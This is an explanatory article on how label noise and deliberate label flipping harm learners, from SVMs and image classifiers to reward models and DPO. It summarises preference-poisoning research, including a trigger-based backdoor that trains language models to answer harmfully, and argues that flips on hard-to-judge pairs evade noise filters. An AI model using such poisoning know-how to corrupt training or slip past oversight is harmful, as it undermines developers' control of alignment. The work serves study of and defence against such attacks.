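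If an adversary can rewrite whole examples, how much it gains by choosing which ones depends on the learner. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who rewrites a random subset with one who selects the subset after seeing all the data. The selection makes almost no difference against fast learners that have to handle any mix of cases, but it can matter much more against learners designed for one known mix. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are problems of the second kind that a fast learner can solve when a random subset is corrupted at some rate, but on which no fast learner reaches even 51% accuracy when a selective adversary corrupts examples at a hundredth of that rate. Such problems also exist for any ratio larger than a hundred.

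### Errors that stay below the threshold

Concentrated errors can also cause trouble without overturning any majority. Massart noise, or bounded noise, is the case-by-case noise described earlier, applied to labels that would otherwise all be right. The flip rate never exceeds η, which is below one half, so a learner with unlimited time could find the right rule.

A fast learner may be unable to find an accurate rule when some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) studies rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. Under uniform noise, where every label is equally likely to be flipped, known algorithms learn such rules to any accuracy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Under Massart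 noise, the chance of a flip can vary from case to case, up to a limit η. No polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee an error below some fixed fraction of η, even if the right rule agrees with almost all the labels. The proof assumes that no fast method exists for Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers widely believe to be hard.

Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong on 1% of the cases and that all the others are right. The right rule then disagrees with only 0.4% of all the labels. Yet the best general guarantee for a fast algorithm is an error just above 40%, because the guarantee depends on the highest noise rate for any one case. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) describes the evidence that fast algorithms cannot do better as strong.

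These are worst-case results. The difficult datasets arrange the cases so that finding the rule would amount to breaking a code, and natural data need not be arranged that way. In the example above, an ordinary algorithm might well learn the rule from the 99% of cases with clean labels, but the theorems rule out a general guarantee that it will.

*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable result, but it assumes that no cases lie within a strip around the boundary. The paper's algorithm still guarantees only an error slightly above η, but it needs no more labels than the best known method for uniform noise, apart from minor factors. Halving the strip's width quadruples the number of labels needed.

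### Training on uncertain cases

The algorithm by Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives more weight to examples near its current boundary, using the formula 1/(d + γ), where d is an example's distance from that boundary and γ is the half-width of the empty strip. If γ is 0.05, an example on the boundary has a weight of 20 and one at a distance of 0.95 has a weight of 1. An earlier method trained only on examples within a band around the current boundary. Under Massart noise, emphasizing examples near the boundary is safe and helps make the guarantee possible. But if directed corruption has already flipped the labels there, the algorithm gives those labels the most weight.

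Developers can create the same emphasis when they choose which cases to label. Labels cost money, and a label on a case the model already handles well adds little. Developers therefore often use active learning, requesting labels mainly for cases where the current model is unsure.

Suppose that borderline cases make up a fifth of the pool, and that 10% of their labels are corrupted but no others are. In a random sample, about 2% of the labels will be corrupted. If the developer labels only the borderline cases, 10% of the training labels will be corrupted, even though the judges are no less honest than before.

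Active learning also helps an adversary with a fixed budget. In a training set made up entirely of hard-to-judge questions with q = 0.55, an adversary who controls 2% of the labels can overturn the answers to 40% of the questions. In the mixed set of 1,000 questions, controlling the same percentage overturned 22%.

This argument applies only if the model and the judges are unsure about the same cases. If a model is unsure about the rare palm lesions mentioned earlier but pathologists recognise them 95% of the time, selecting them does not make them easy to corrupt, because the adversary still has to flip 45% of their labels.

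### The assumptions behind the threshold

The calculations above assume many labels on each kind of case. If each case has one label and the learner memorises it, one flip corrupts one case, whether the case is easy or hard. With three labels, overturning a unanimous vote takes two flips and overturning a 2–1 vote takes one, so targeting split votes at most doubles the damage. The ninefold advantage of targeting cases at q = 0.55 rather than q = 0.95 appears only when there are enough labels for the observed shares to be close to those values.

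A dataset with a single label per case can still meet this condition, because most learners pool the labels of similar cases. For example, a thousand similar-looking lesions can act as one kind of case with a thousand labels. The threshold applies to the groups of cases that the model treats alike, which depend on its design and training.

The learner must also be flexible enough to answer borderline cases differently from the clear cases next to them. Suppose cases lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and the right answer is "yes" above 5 and "no" below. Those between 4 and 6 are hard to judge and make up a fifth of the total, split equally on either side of 5. An adversary lowers the share of right labels to 45% throughout this range. A flexible learner reverses its answers on both sides of 5 and gets 20% of all cases wrong. A learner that can only choose a single cut-off can't reverse both sides.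 Its best fit to the corrupted labels is a cut-off at 4 or 6, which gets 10% of all cases wrong.

Rigidity can also spread the damage to clear cases. Suppose a learner's features do not distinguish borderline cases from clear ones, so it has to give one answer to a group with ten borderline cases for every clear one. If 45% of the borderline labels and 95% of the clear ones are right, the right answer has only 49.5% of the group's labels. The learner then gets the clear cases wrong as well, although nobody corrupted their labels.

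## Do classifier experiments show that errors near the boundary are the worst ones?

Classifier experiments mostly show the opposite. Two sets of experiments compared label flips near the decision boundary with flips far from it, and the far flips did more damage in both. However, both treated every honest label as correct, so neither tested hard-to-judge cases. Studies of real annotators' errors come closer to testing such cases. In these studies, people's errors fall mostly on misleading images and can reduce accuracy far more than the same number of errors spread evenly within each class.

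### Flipping the nearest or the farthest labels

The older experiments used support vector machines (SVMs), a type of classifier that was popular before deep learning. An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. A linear SVM draws a straight boundary, while an RBF SVM can curve its boundary around groups of points.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, compared several ways to choose which labels to flip. "Nearest-first" flips the points closest to the boundary, like a thoughtless labeller who gets the difficult cases wrong. "Furthest-first" flips the farthest points, like a malicious labeller who mislabels easy cases. They also tested random flips and flips optimised to do as much harm as possible. Each SVM learned from 100 artificial points, 20 of them with flipped labels. The table shows the error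 rates on 800 clean test points.

| Data and model | No flips | Random | Nearest | Farthest | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight pattern, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

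Flipping the labels of points farthest from the boundary did more damage than flipping those nearest to it in all four settings, though the difference was small in the last. The paper calls flipping the nearest points first the least effective strategy, but random flips did slightly less harm in three of the four settings.

The optimised flips were worse than either, so distance from the boundary does not fully determine which errors are worst. The most harmful flips act in combination, and in one case they tilted a straight boundary by almost 90 degrees. Xiao and colleagues also tested ten real datasets with 200 training examples each. On many of them, optimised flips of 10% of the labels made an RBF SVM no more accurate than guessing.

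These attacks assume a powerful adversary. In a follow-up, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data and the learner perfectly, and for whom every label is equally difficult to flip. Treating all flips as equally difficult favours flips on clear cases, which a reviewer would presumably notice more easily.

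An adversary who can add new training examples needs very few of them to damage a small model. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studied this kind of attack. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single added example raised an SVM's error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. But the adversary designed both the example and its label, so we can't infer from this result which existing labels are most dangerous to get wrong.

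### Why clear cases have leverage

Mislabelling a clear case has a large effect because of how these models measure error. An SVM gives each case a score, f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class and whose magnitude grows with distance from the boundary. Training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. Flipping the label of a correctly labelled case with a score of 0.1 raises its loss from 0.9 to 1.1. If the score is 5, the flip raises the loss from 0 to 6.

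Reward models and most neural classifiers use a version of the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where f(x) is the model's score. Flipping a label that agrees with the model raises this loss by the size of the score. The increase is 0.2 when the model gives its answer a probability of 55%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

A linear model can reduce a large loss of this kind by moving its boundary or by becoming less confident everywhere. Cases with extreme feature values also affect the boundary more, because training adjusts each weight in proportion to the feature's value. Statisticians call this leverage. In Long and Servedio's four-point dataset, it allowed a few flipped copies of one distant point to tilt the boundary.

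Flipping a label close to the boundary has little effect on where the classifier places the boundary. If the flipped labels fall on both sides, as they do when the nearest points are flipped first, their effects also largely cancel out.

### The same comparison with neural networks

Oyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2022, using a small network with only two hidden layers. They generated points in two dimensions from up to ten classes, some of which overlapped, with 100 training points per class. Because they had designed the data, they knew the exact probability of each class at every point. They then flipped labels in five ways that depend on the case, at overall rates from 0 to 100%:

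- "Uniform-x" gives every point the same chance of a flip and favours plausible wrong labels.
- "Resampling" flips points more often when their true class is improbable at that location, which happens mostly where classes overlap.
- "Inverse resampling" flips points more often when their true class is probable.
- "GapMin" mostly flips points near a boundary, to the most likely wrong class.
- "GapMax" mostly flips points far from any boundary, also to the most likely wrong class.

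GapMax was the most harmful, significantly lowering the network's accuracy on clean test data even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Uniform-x did no more harm than class-dependent noise, so making the wrong labels plausible was not enough to cause extra harm, and it also mattered which points received them. Oyen and colleagues again found GapMax most harmful at low noise rates in five dimensions with up to 50 classes, although the difference between case-dependent and class-dependent noise shrank as the number of classes grew.

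The paper's theoretical claim is that the worst-case noise falls on clear cases, where the true class is most probable compared with its nearest rival. The published version keeps this claim and concludes that such noise lowers accuracy most. The abstract's warning about noise that "targets decision boundaries" is easy to misread as a reference to errors on borderline cases, but the boundaries it refers to are new ones. When enough clear cases of one class receive the label of another, the network learns a boundary in a region that previously had none.

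The result arises partly because each noise type flips a large share of the labels in the places it targets. Flipping every label in a region with a 55–45 split adds only 10 errors per 100 cases, as with the close-value cases above, while doing so in a region with a 95–5 split adds 90. An adversary who flipped only enough labels to reverse each answer would do equal damage per flip in both regions.

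GapMin is also a weak test of boundary errors because its formula gives the highest flip probability to points on the wrong side of a boundary, such as a member of class A that lies where class B is more common. The flip changes this point's label to B, which is the best prediction for that location, so some of GapMin's "errors" help the learner. A bias that pushed borderline labels towards the less likely class would do more harm, but none of the five noise types isolates this.

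### Photographs with errors on the clearest cases

Oyen and colleagues also flipped labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of 60,000 small photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes, using two kinds of noise. Class noise moved labels between visually similar classes, regardless of what the individual image looked like. "Feature noise" used the GapMax rule, so it fell mostly on images that a program scored as most typical of their class. They did not test noise near the boundary on these photographs.

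The experiment compared a standard image network trained alone with one trained using each of four methods for coping with bad labels. CleanLab removes suspicious examples, and Co-Teaching has two networks select training examples for each other. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and symmetric cross-entropy is a more noise-tolerant loss. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when 40% of the training labels were wrong and mislabelled examples of each class were assigned to one of two neighbouring classes.

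| Method | Class noise | Feature noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 60.8% | 2.7 points |
| CleanLab | 86.3% | 84.3% | 2.0 points |
| Co-Teaching | 71.3% | 67.8% | 3.5 points |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 82.7% | 77.7% | 5.0 points |
| MixUp | 86.3% | 78.3% | 8.0 points |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, the two kinds of noise differed by about one point or less with each of the four methods. The size of the effect also depends on how the experimenters measure typicality. For the table, Oyen and colleagues used a program that compares shapes. When they used the features of a trained network instead, MixUp's gap at 40% noise shrank from 8.0 to 4.5 points.

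At higher noise rates, concentrated errors can do less harm than errors spread throughout each class. When 60% of the labels were wrong and each class's errors all went to one neighbouring class, MixUp reached 12% accuracy with class noise and 42% with feature noise. At this rate, class noise makes wrong labels outnumber right ones throughout each class, while feature noise presumably left some kinds of image with mostly correct labels.

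### Benchmarks with errors that depend on the image

More recent benchmarks often include instance-dependent noise, which does not necessarily concentrate errors on difficult images. In their medical benchmark, Ma and colleagues draw each image's flip rate at random around the overall noise rate, regardless of how hard the image is to diagnose, so the image affects only which wrong label is chosen. This noise closely resembles uniform-x, which was no worse than class-dependent noise in Oyen and colleagues' experiments.

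Ma and colleagues tested ten methods on seven medical datasets and found that performance fell substantially under heavy noise and under real clinical label errors. But the real and simulated errors were in different datasets, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the noise from the difficulty of the images.

*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) compares recent methods on several kinds of label noise. DivideMix, which treats suspicious labels as missing and fills them in with the model's own predictions, reached 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, where the errors depend on the image. That is slightly more than the 74.2% it reached with 50% uniform noise. Its accuracy was only 52.3% when 40% of the labels were wrong and all the errors in each class went to one other class, so for this method that pattern did far more harm than dependence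 on the image. Most other methods in the comparison did at most about three points worse with that pattern than with instance-dependent noise, but ANNE did 12 points worse.

Islam and colleagues tie the errors more closely to difficulty. They can start with only the examples that every classifier in a pool labels correctly, degrade them, and have the pool label them again, so any new errors must come from the degradation. They built 90 test settings from photographs, handwritten digits and tabular records. Co-Teaching and DivideMix failed on some of these settings in ways they did not with similar amounts of noise from unreliable raters.

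### Errors that real annotators make

The best evidence that errors on hard cases do extra damage comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021). They created CIFAR-10N by paying online workers to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. All three agreed on 60% of the images.

For comparison, they generated artificial labels with the same confusion rates between classes. If workers labelled a certain share of trucks "automobile", the same share had that label in the artificial set, but those trucks were chosen at random. The two datasets have the same number of errors and the same mix of wrong classes, and differ only in which images of a class are mislabelled.

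With correct labels, a standard network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. The table shows how many percentage points it lost with each kind of error, calculated from the accuracies and gaps that Wei and colleagues report.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Loss from human errors | Loss from artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
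| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17% | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40% | 21.2 | 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10, human labelling errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as artificial ones at the highest noise rate, and about six times as much at the lowest. The network also memorised wrong human labels more easily. Wei and colleagues attribute this to annotators making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. If several annotators mistake similar-looking trucks for cars, most of those trucks can end up labelled as cars, even though most trucks overall have the right label. As evidence, they sorted the images of each class into five groups by visual similarity and found that confusion rates differed between groups far more than chance would explain.

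The difference almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, possibly because many of its labels are wrong or debatable across whole classes. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so moving the errors to different images could not make the correct label the most common. Some labels counted as errors were also reasonable. For example, workers labelled a photo of a man holding a flatfish "man", while the official label was "flatfish".

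Some training methods can remove most of the gap between the damage from human errors and from artificial ones. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, DivideMix lost only 0.3 points more from human errors than from artificial ones, and another method, ELR, did slightly better with the human errors. Zhu and colleagues' simple classifier, using features learned without labels, also did well with the same human labels. Much of the damage therefore seems to arise when a network learns its features from the wrong labels.

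These artificial errors copied the human confusion rates, so they were not uniform. Fan and Li provide a rougher comparison with uniform noise. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy in their tables is 96.6% with 50% uniform noise and 93.5% with 40% human errors. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 78.8% and 66.6%. Accuracy was about 3 and 12 points lower with human errors, despite the lower noise rate.

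The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the results come from different papers and training set-ups. For standard training on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, Fan and Li report an accuracy of 67.7%, while Wei and colleagues report 77.7%. This 10-point difference is larger than the gap between human and artificial errors.

### Which errors are worse, and when?

A simple example shows how much the damage depends on the learner. As before, cases lie evenly on a scale from 0 to 10, and the right answer is "yes" above 5. An adversary can change 20% of all labels from "yes" to "no", either just above the boundary (between 5 and 7) or on the clearest "yes" cases (between 8 and 10). All other labels are correct. The table shows the share of all cases that each learner then gets wrong, given unlimited data and no penalty on large weights.

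| Learner | Flips between 5 and 7 | Flips between 8 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off that minimises the number of mistakes | 20% | 0% |
| Linear model with logistic loss | 20% | about a third |
| Linear model with hinge loss | 20% | 50% |
| Flexible model that follows the local majority | 20% | 20% |

After the flips near the boundary, a cut-off at 7 fits the corrupted labels perfectly, so all four learners make the same mistakes. After the flips on clear cases, no single cut-off fits. A learner that minimizes the number of mistakes keeps its cut-off at 5 and disagrees with the flipped labels. The hinge loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the best fit is to answer "no" everywhere. The flexible model gives wrong answers only where the labels are wrong. A large neural network is probably closest to the flexible model, so leverage should matter less for it than for an SVM.

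The damage also depends on the direction of the flips. If the adversary spread either set of flips evenly over both sides of the boundary, their effects on the two linear models would cancel and the boundary would stay at 5. With several features, flips on distant cases could still rotate the boundary.

The attacker's budget matters most when honest labels are unreliable. If honest judges were right only 55% of the time between 5 and 7, flipping just over 1% of all labels would reverse the flexible model's answers there, while reversing its answers on the clearest cases would take 10%. With a budget of 2%, only the attack on the hard cases would succeed. But if the 55–45 split came from real differences between the cases and not from judges' mistakes, attacking the hard cases would do no more harm per flip than attacking the clear ones.

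## What happens when the corrupted feedback is a comparison between two answers?

Corrupting a comparison swaps the winner and the loser. The effect on training depends on how differently the model represents the two answers, not on its confidence in them. Flips on near-identical answers therefore tend to do little damage, unless the small difference between them matters a lot. Experiments with simulated robots mostly fit this account. The main exception is training with a filter for noisy labels, where the filter tends to miss flips on close pairs.

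### From comparisons to a trained model

In the Bradley–Terry model, answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. To fit the scores, a developer minimises the logistic loss, −ln σ(r_w − r_l), over all comparisons, where w is the recorded winner and l the recorded loser.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model on these scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point, the reference model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

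Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that dates from 2023, needs no separate reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarise how it follows from RLHF. The penalised problem has an exact solution. If the reference model gives answer y the probability π_ref(y), the best new model gives it

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

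where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Both answers to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

z = β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The DPO loss for one comparison is −ln σ(z). DPO scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

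### What one flipped comparison changes

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is opposite to the gradient. For one comparison, the gradient is

−β · σ(−z) · [∇ ln π(w) − ∇ ln π(l)]

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The factor σ(−z) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded loser being the better answer, so the update is large when the label contradicts the model's prediction and small when it confirms it. Flipping the label reverses the direction and changes the factor to σ(z). The table shows the size of the update with the original and flipped labels, as multiples of β times the bracketed term.

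| Model's probability for the right answer | Pull of the correct label | Opposite pull of the flipped label | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

The total is always 1 because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Yang and colleagues proved the result for log-linear models, which have one adjustable weight for each feature of an answer. In these models the bracket is the difference between the two answers' features, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. In a neural network the formula still holds at every step, but the shift varies as the parameters change. The formula also holds for reward models, where the bracket contains the gradients of the two scores.

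In a linear model, pairs with very different features are often also the pairs the model is most confident about. Flipped labels on clear cases can therefore have large effects, as they did in the experiments with support vector machines, but the difference in features determines the size of the shift.

The theorem also limits how much one flip can do. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, the vectors of two answers differ by at most 2, and a flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. To make training settle on a chosen set of weights, the attacker has to cancel the gradient that the clean data produce there. Yang and colleagues conclude that this takes at least G/(2β) flips, where G is the length of that gradient. If the vectors in the available pairs differ by only 0.1, the minimum is twenty times as high.

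### When the two answers are nearly identical

Flipping the label on a pair of nearly identical answers barely changes the gradient, but the model would not have learned much from the correct label either. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model can learn about the same features from other comparisons.

Suppose a reward model has a single feature. In half of the comparisons, the answers differ by 1 in this feature and 95% of the labels are right. In the other half, the answers differ by only 0.1 and an adversary has made every label wrong. In total, 52.5% of the labels are wrong, and uniform noise at that rate would teach the model to prefer the wrong answers. But for the same prediction error, a clear pair changes the feature's weight ten times as much as a near-identical pair, so the model still learns the right direction. It prefers the right answer with a probability of 89%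 on the clear pairs and 55% on the near-identical ones.

Now suppose the near-identical answers differ in a feature that never varies among the clear pairs, such as one wrong sign in a long proof. The clear pairs then can't correct mistakes about that feature. If a share p of the labels on the near-identical pairs is right, their average pull is proportional to p − σ(z), so the model settles where σ(z) = p. The size of the feature difference affects how quickly the model gets there, but not where it ends up. At p = 0.55, flipping just over 5% of these labels from right to wrong still reverses the model's preference if training runs long enough.

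The same formula gives the effect of flips on the score difference. If 2% of the labels on a clear kind of pair flip from right to wrong, p falls from 0.95 to 0.93 and the score difference falls from 2.94 to 2.59. On a borderline kind, p falls from 0.55 to 0.53 and the score difference falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The change is more than four times as large for the clear pairs, but the borderline pairs come much closer to reversing.

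Similarity here means similarity in the features the model can use. In a second paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai used a small language model to convert 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts into features. In 35,256 comparisons, the two answers had identical features, so flipping the label had no effect. The small model read only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and answer together, so when the prompt was long, both answers were probably cut off entirely.

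### Flips on the pairs that a reward model finds closest

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares flips on close pairs with uniform flips. In the experiments, simulated robots learn to move without access to the true reward. A scripted judge that knows the true reward compares two short clips of movement and picks the one with the higher total reward. A reward model learns from these choices, and the robots train on its scores.

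The experimenters flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the judge's choices. They either picked the flips at random or flipped the pairs for which the reward model predicted the most similar total rewards. The second method corrupts every label among the pairs the model is least sure about. Those pairs need not be close in value, since a partly trained reward model can be unsure about two clips of very different quality.

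The table shows the average return, which is the total true reward that the trained robot collects in one attempt.

| Task | Flipped pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah | Closest | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Closest | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Quadruped | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
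| Quadruped | Closest | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the agent learned almost nothing on HalfCheetah when the flips were on the closest pairs, but reached a return of 309 when they were random. But on Walker with 20% noise, the average return was slightly higher with flips on the closest pairs (674) than with random flips (633).

Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. For Walker at 20% noise, the standard deviation was 214 with flips on the closest pairs and 153 with random flips, so a difference of 41 could easily be due to chance. For HalfCheetah at 40% noise, the standard deviations were 5 and 102, so the gap of about 300 is probably real.

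Li and colleagues also tested three robot-arm tasks, Hammer, Button Press and Sweep Into. In all three, flips on the closest pairs gave a lower average return than random flips at every noise rate. In Button Press at 40% noise, for example, the average return was 68 with flips on the closest pairs and 1,238 with random flips.

### The role of the noise filter

All the results above come from training with RIME, a method designed for noisy comparisons. RIME checks each label against the reward model's current prediction. It keeps labels that fit the prediction and can reverse those that strongly contradict it. When the model rates a pair at 50–50, a flipped label does not strongly contradict the prediction, so the filter has no basis for rejecting it.

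Li and colleagues also trained the robots with three methods that have no filter, called PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. They repeated the comparison for a second kind of concentrated noise, which falls more often on pairs of clips with similar movements, whatever the reward model predicts. Each method has 24 settings, from six tasks and four noise rates. The table counts the settings in which concentrated flips did more harm than random flips, based on the average returns in the paper.

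| Method | Flips on pairs with the closest predicted reward | Flips on pairs with similar movements |
|---|---|---|
| RIME (with a filter) | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| PEBBLE | 11 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| RUNE | 13 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| SURF | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

If the placement of the flips made no difference, we would expect about 12 of 24. So without a filter, flips on the pairs with the closest predicted reward were about as harmful as random flips, and flips on similar movements were somewhat less harmful. Li and colleagues suggest that similar movements earn similar rewards, so a wrong preference between them distorts the reward model less. The counts are only a rough guide because they don't reflect the size of each difference or the spread between runs.

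On HalfCheetah at 40% noise, for example, PEBBLE's return was 234 after random flips and 188 after flips on the closest pairs, which is not a clear difference given standard deviations of about 150. RIME's return was higher after random flips, at 309, but fell to 2 after flips on the closest pairs. The uncorrected flips may have introduced errors into the reward model, leading RIME's filter to reject correct labels that contradicted it. However, the two methods may differ in more than the filter, so the experiment does not prove that the filter was the cause.

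Flips that evade the filter don't always do more damage than random ones. The experimenters also used the right answers to choose the flips that RIME would rate most plausible. With 40% of the labels wrong, these flips reduced the return on HalfCheetah to 26. But on Walker, the return was higher with these flips than with random ones at all four noise rates.

### A judge that was wrong almost half the time

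In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the scripted judge with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that can process images as well as text. One task was CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The judge saw two images and chose the one with the pole closer to vertical.

The smallest model chose the wrong image in 45.8% of comparisons, yet the resulting controller reached a return of −201 (closer to zero is better). When random flips made the same share of labels wrong, the return was −2,237.

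Most of the judge's errors were on pairs of images that looked almost the same. In one example, the pole leaned left in one image and right in the other, at nearly the same angle. Both positions are almost equally good, so this is a close-value case. The labels were presumably much more reliable on pairs with a large difference in angle, and the reward model learns most from those pairs. Random flips corrupt those pairs as well. By the formula for uniform noise, a flip rate of 45.8% multiplies the number of labels needed by about 140.

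The advantage did not extend to the larger models, which had much lower error rates. A medium-sized judge was wrong on 7.0% of comparisons and gave a return of −158, compared with −22 for random flips at the same rate. The largest was wrong on 0.8% and gave −46, compared with −23. These results may be due to chance, since the experimenters ran the larger models only once. The remaining errors may also have shared a bias.

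The second task, in which a robot arm has to move a football into a goal, was too hard for all three judges. They were wrong on between 30% and 46% of comparisons, and none of the resulting controllers solved the task. Controllers trained with random flips at the same rates also failed. In one mistake, the ball was already in the goal, but the judge classed it as out of view and chose the other image. This case was hard to judge because the detail was easy to overlook, but the error was serious, since that detail separated success from failure.

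### Attackers who choose which comparisons to flip

Most research on preference poisoning is about how far an attacker can change a model's overall behaviour. In these studies, the most effective label flips tend to be on pairs that are clear-cut for the model.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used DPO to train three language models of about seven billion parameters each on 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. They flipped either random comparisons or those whose two answers a cleanly trained model separated most strongly. In some experiments they also added a trigger, a fixed pattern at the end of each poisoned prompt, to train the model to give harmful answers when the trigger was present.

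With a trigger, choosing which comparisons to flip made a large difference. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, one of the three models, flipping a random 0.5% of the data led to a rating of 2.26 after five passes through the data, while flipping a selected 0.5% led to 3.42. Random flipping took 4% of the data to reach a similar rating, 3.43. Selection helped less without a trigger, where flipping a selected 25% of the data had roughly the same effect as flipping a random 50%.

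A trigger also concentrates corruption. Even if only 0.5% of all labels are wrong, every training prompt that contains the trigger has a wrong label. This probably explains why random flips with a trigger did more damage than selected flips without one.

How much an attacker gains by selecting comparisons also depends on the model and the training method. The most damaging comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who has to guess which model the developer will train would therefore lose much of the advantage of selection. In earlier work on RLHF with a separate reward model, choosing the pairs with the largest reward gap did not help. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages offers some protection.

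Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on Reddit comparisons and trained a log-linear model on them with DPO. They measured the KL divergence between its answer probabilities and those of a model trained on the original labels. The divergence was 0.041 when they flipped labels at random, 0.155 when they flipped the pairs with the most different answers, and 0.289 when they chose flips that would together push the model towards a particular target. A version of DPO that corrects for random noise reduced the damage from random flips but increased the damage from both kinds of selected flips.

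Only 42% of the flips in the targeted attack were among the 30% of pairs with the most different answers, compared with the 30% expected from random choice. The attack therefore owes much of its strength to flips that reinforce each other, as well as to the size of each flip. These figures measure how far the model's behaviour moved, not whether its answers became worse. Yang and colleagues describe a 30% flip rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

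Theoretical work has tried to establish how much corruption an attacker needs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who add new comparisons to a dataset. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, so collecting more honest comparisons makes the attack harder. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum cost of steering a reward model towards a chosen target when the attacker can only flip existing labels.

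Neither set of flipping experiments selected pairs by how reliably people can judge them, and both treated the original labels as correct. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour as much as possible has little reason to flip the labels on near-identical pairs. But flipping them makes sense if the goal is to get the model to approve one subtle kind of error, especially if that error depends on a feature that clear pairs lack.

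## Why is corruption on hard cases difficult to detect and clean?

Most cleaning methods look for labels that conflict with a model's predictions or with other judges' labels. A wrong label on a clear case stands out this way, but on a hard case honest judges are wrong almost as often as they are right, so a corrupted label looks like an ordinary mistake. The labels alone may not show whether any were corrupted, since real ambiguity can produce the same data.

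### What cleaning methods look for

The most common signal of a wrong label is the loss on each training example. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual examples, so early in training the loss is usually low on correct labels and high on wrong ones. The simplest filter discards the examples with the highest loss. Co-Teaching trains two networks that use the loss to choose examples for each other, and DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses to decide which labels to treat as missing.

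Confident learning, the method behind CleanLab, uses predicted probabilities instead. A model trained on one part of the data predicts the labels of the rest. The method flags an example labelled "cat" if the model gives it a probability of "dog" at least as high as the average it gives to examples labelled "dog".

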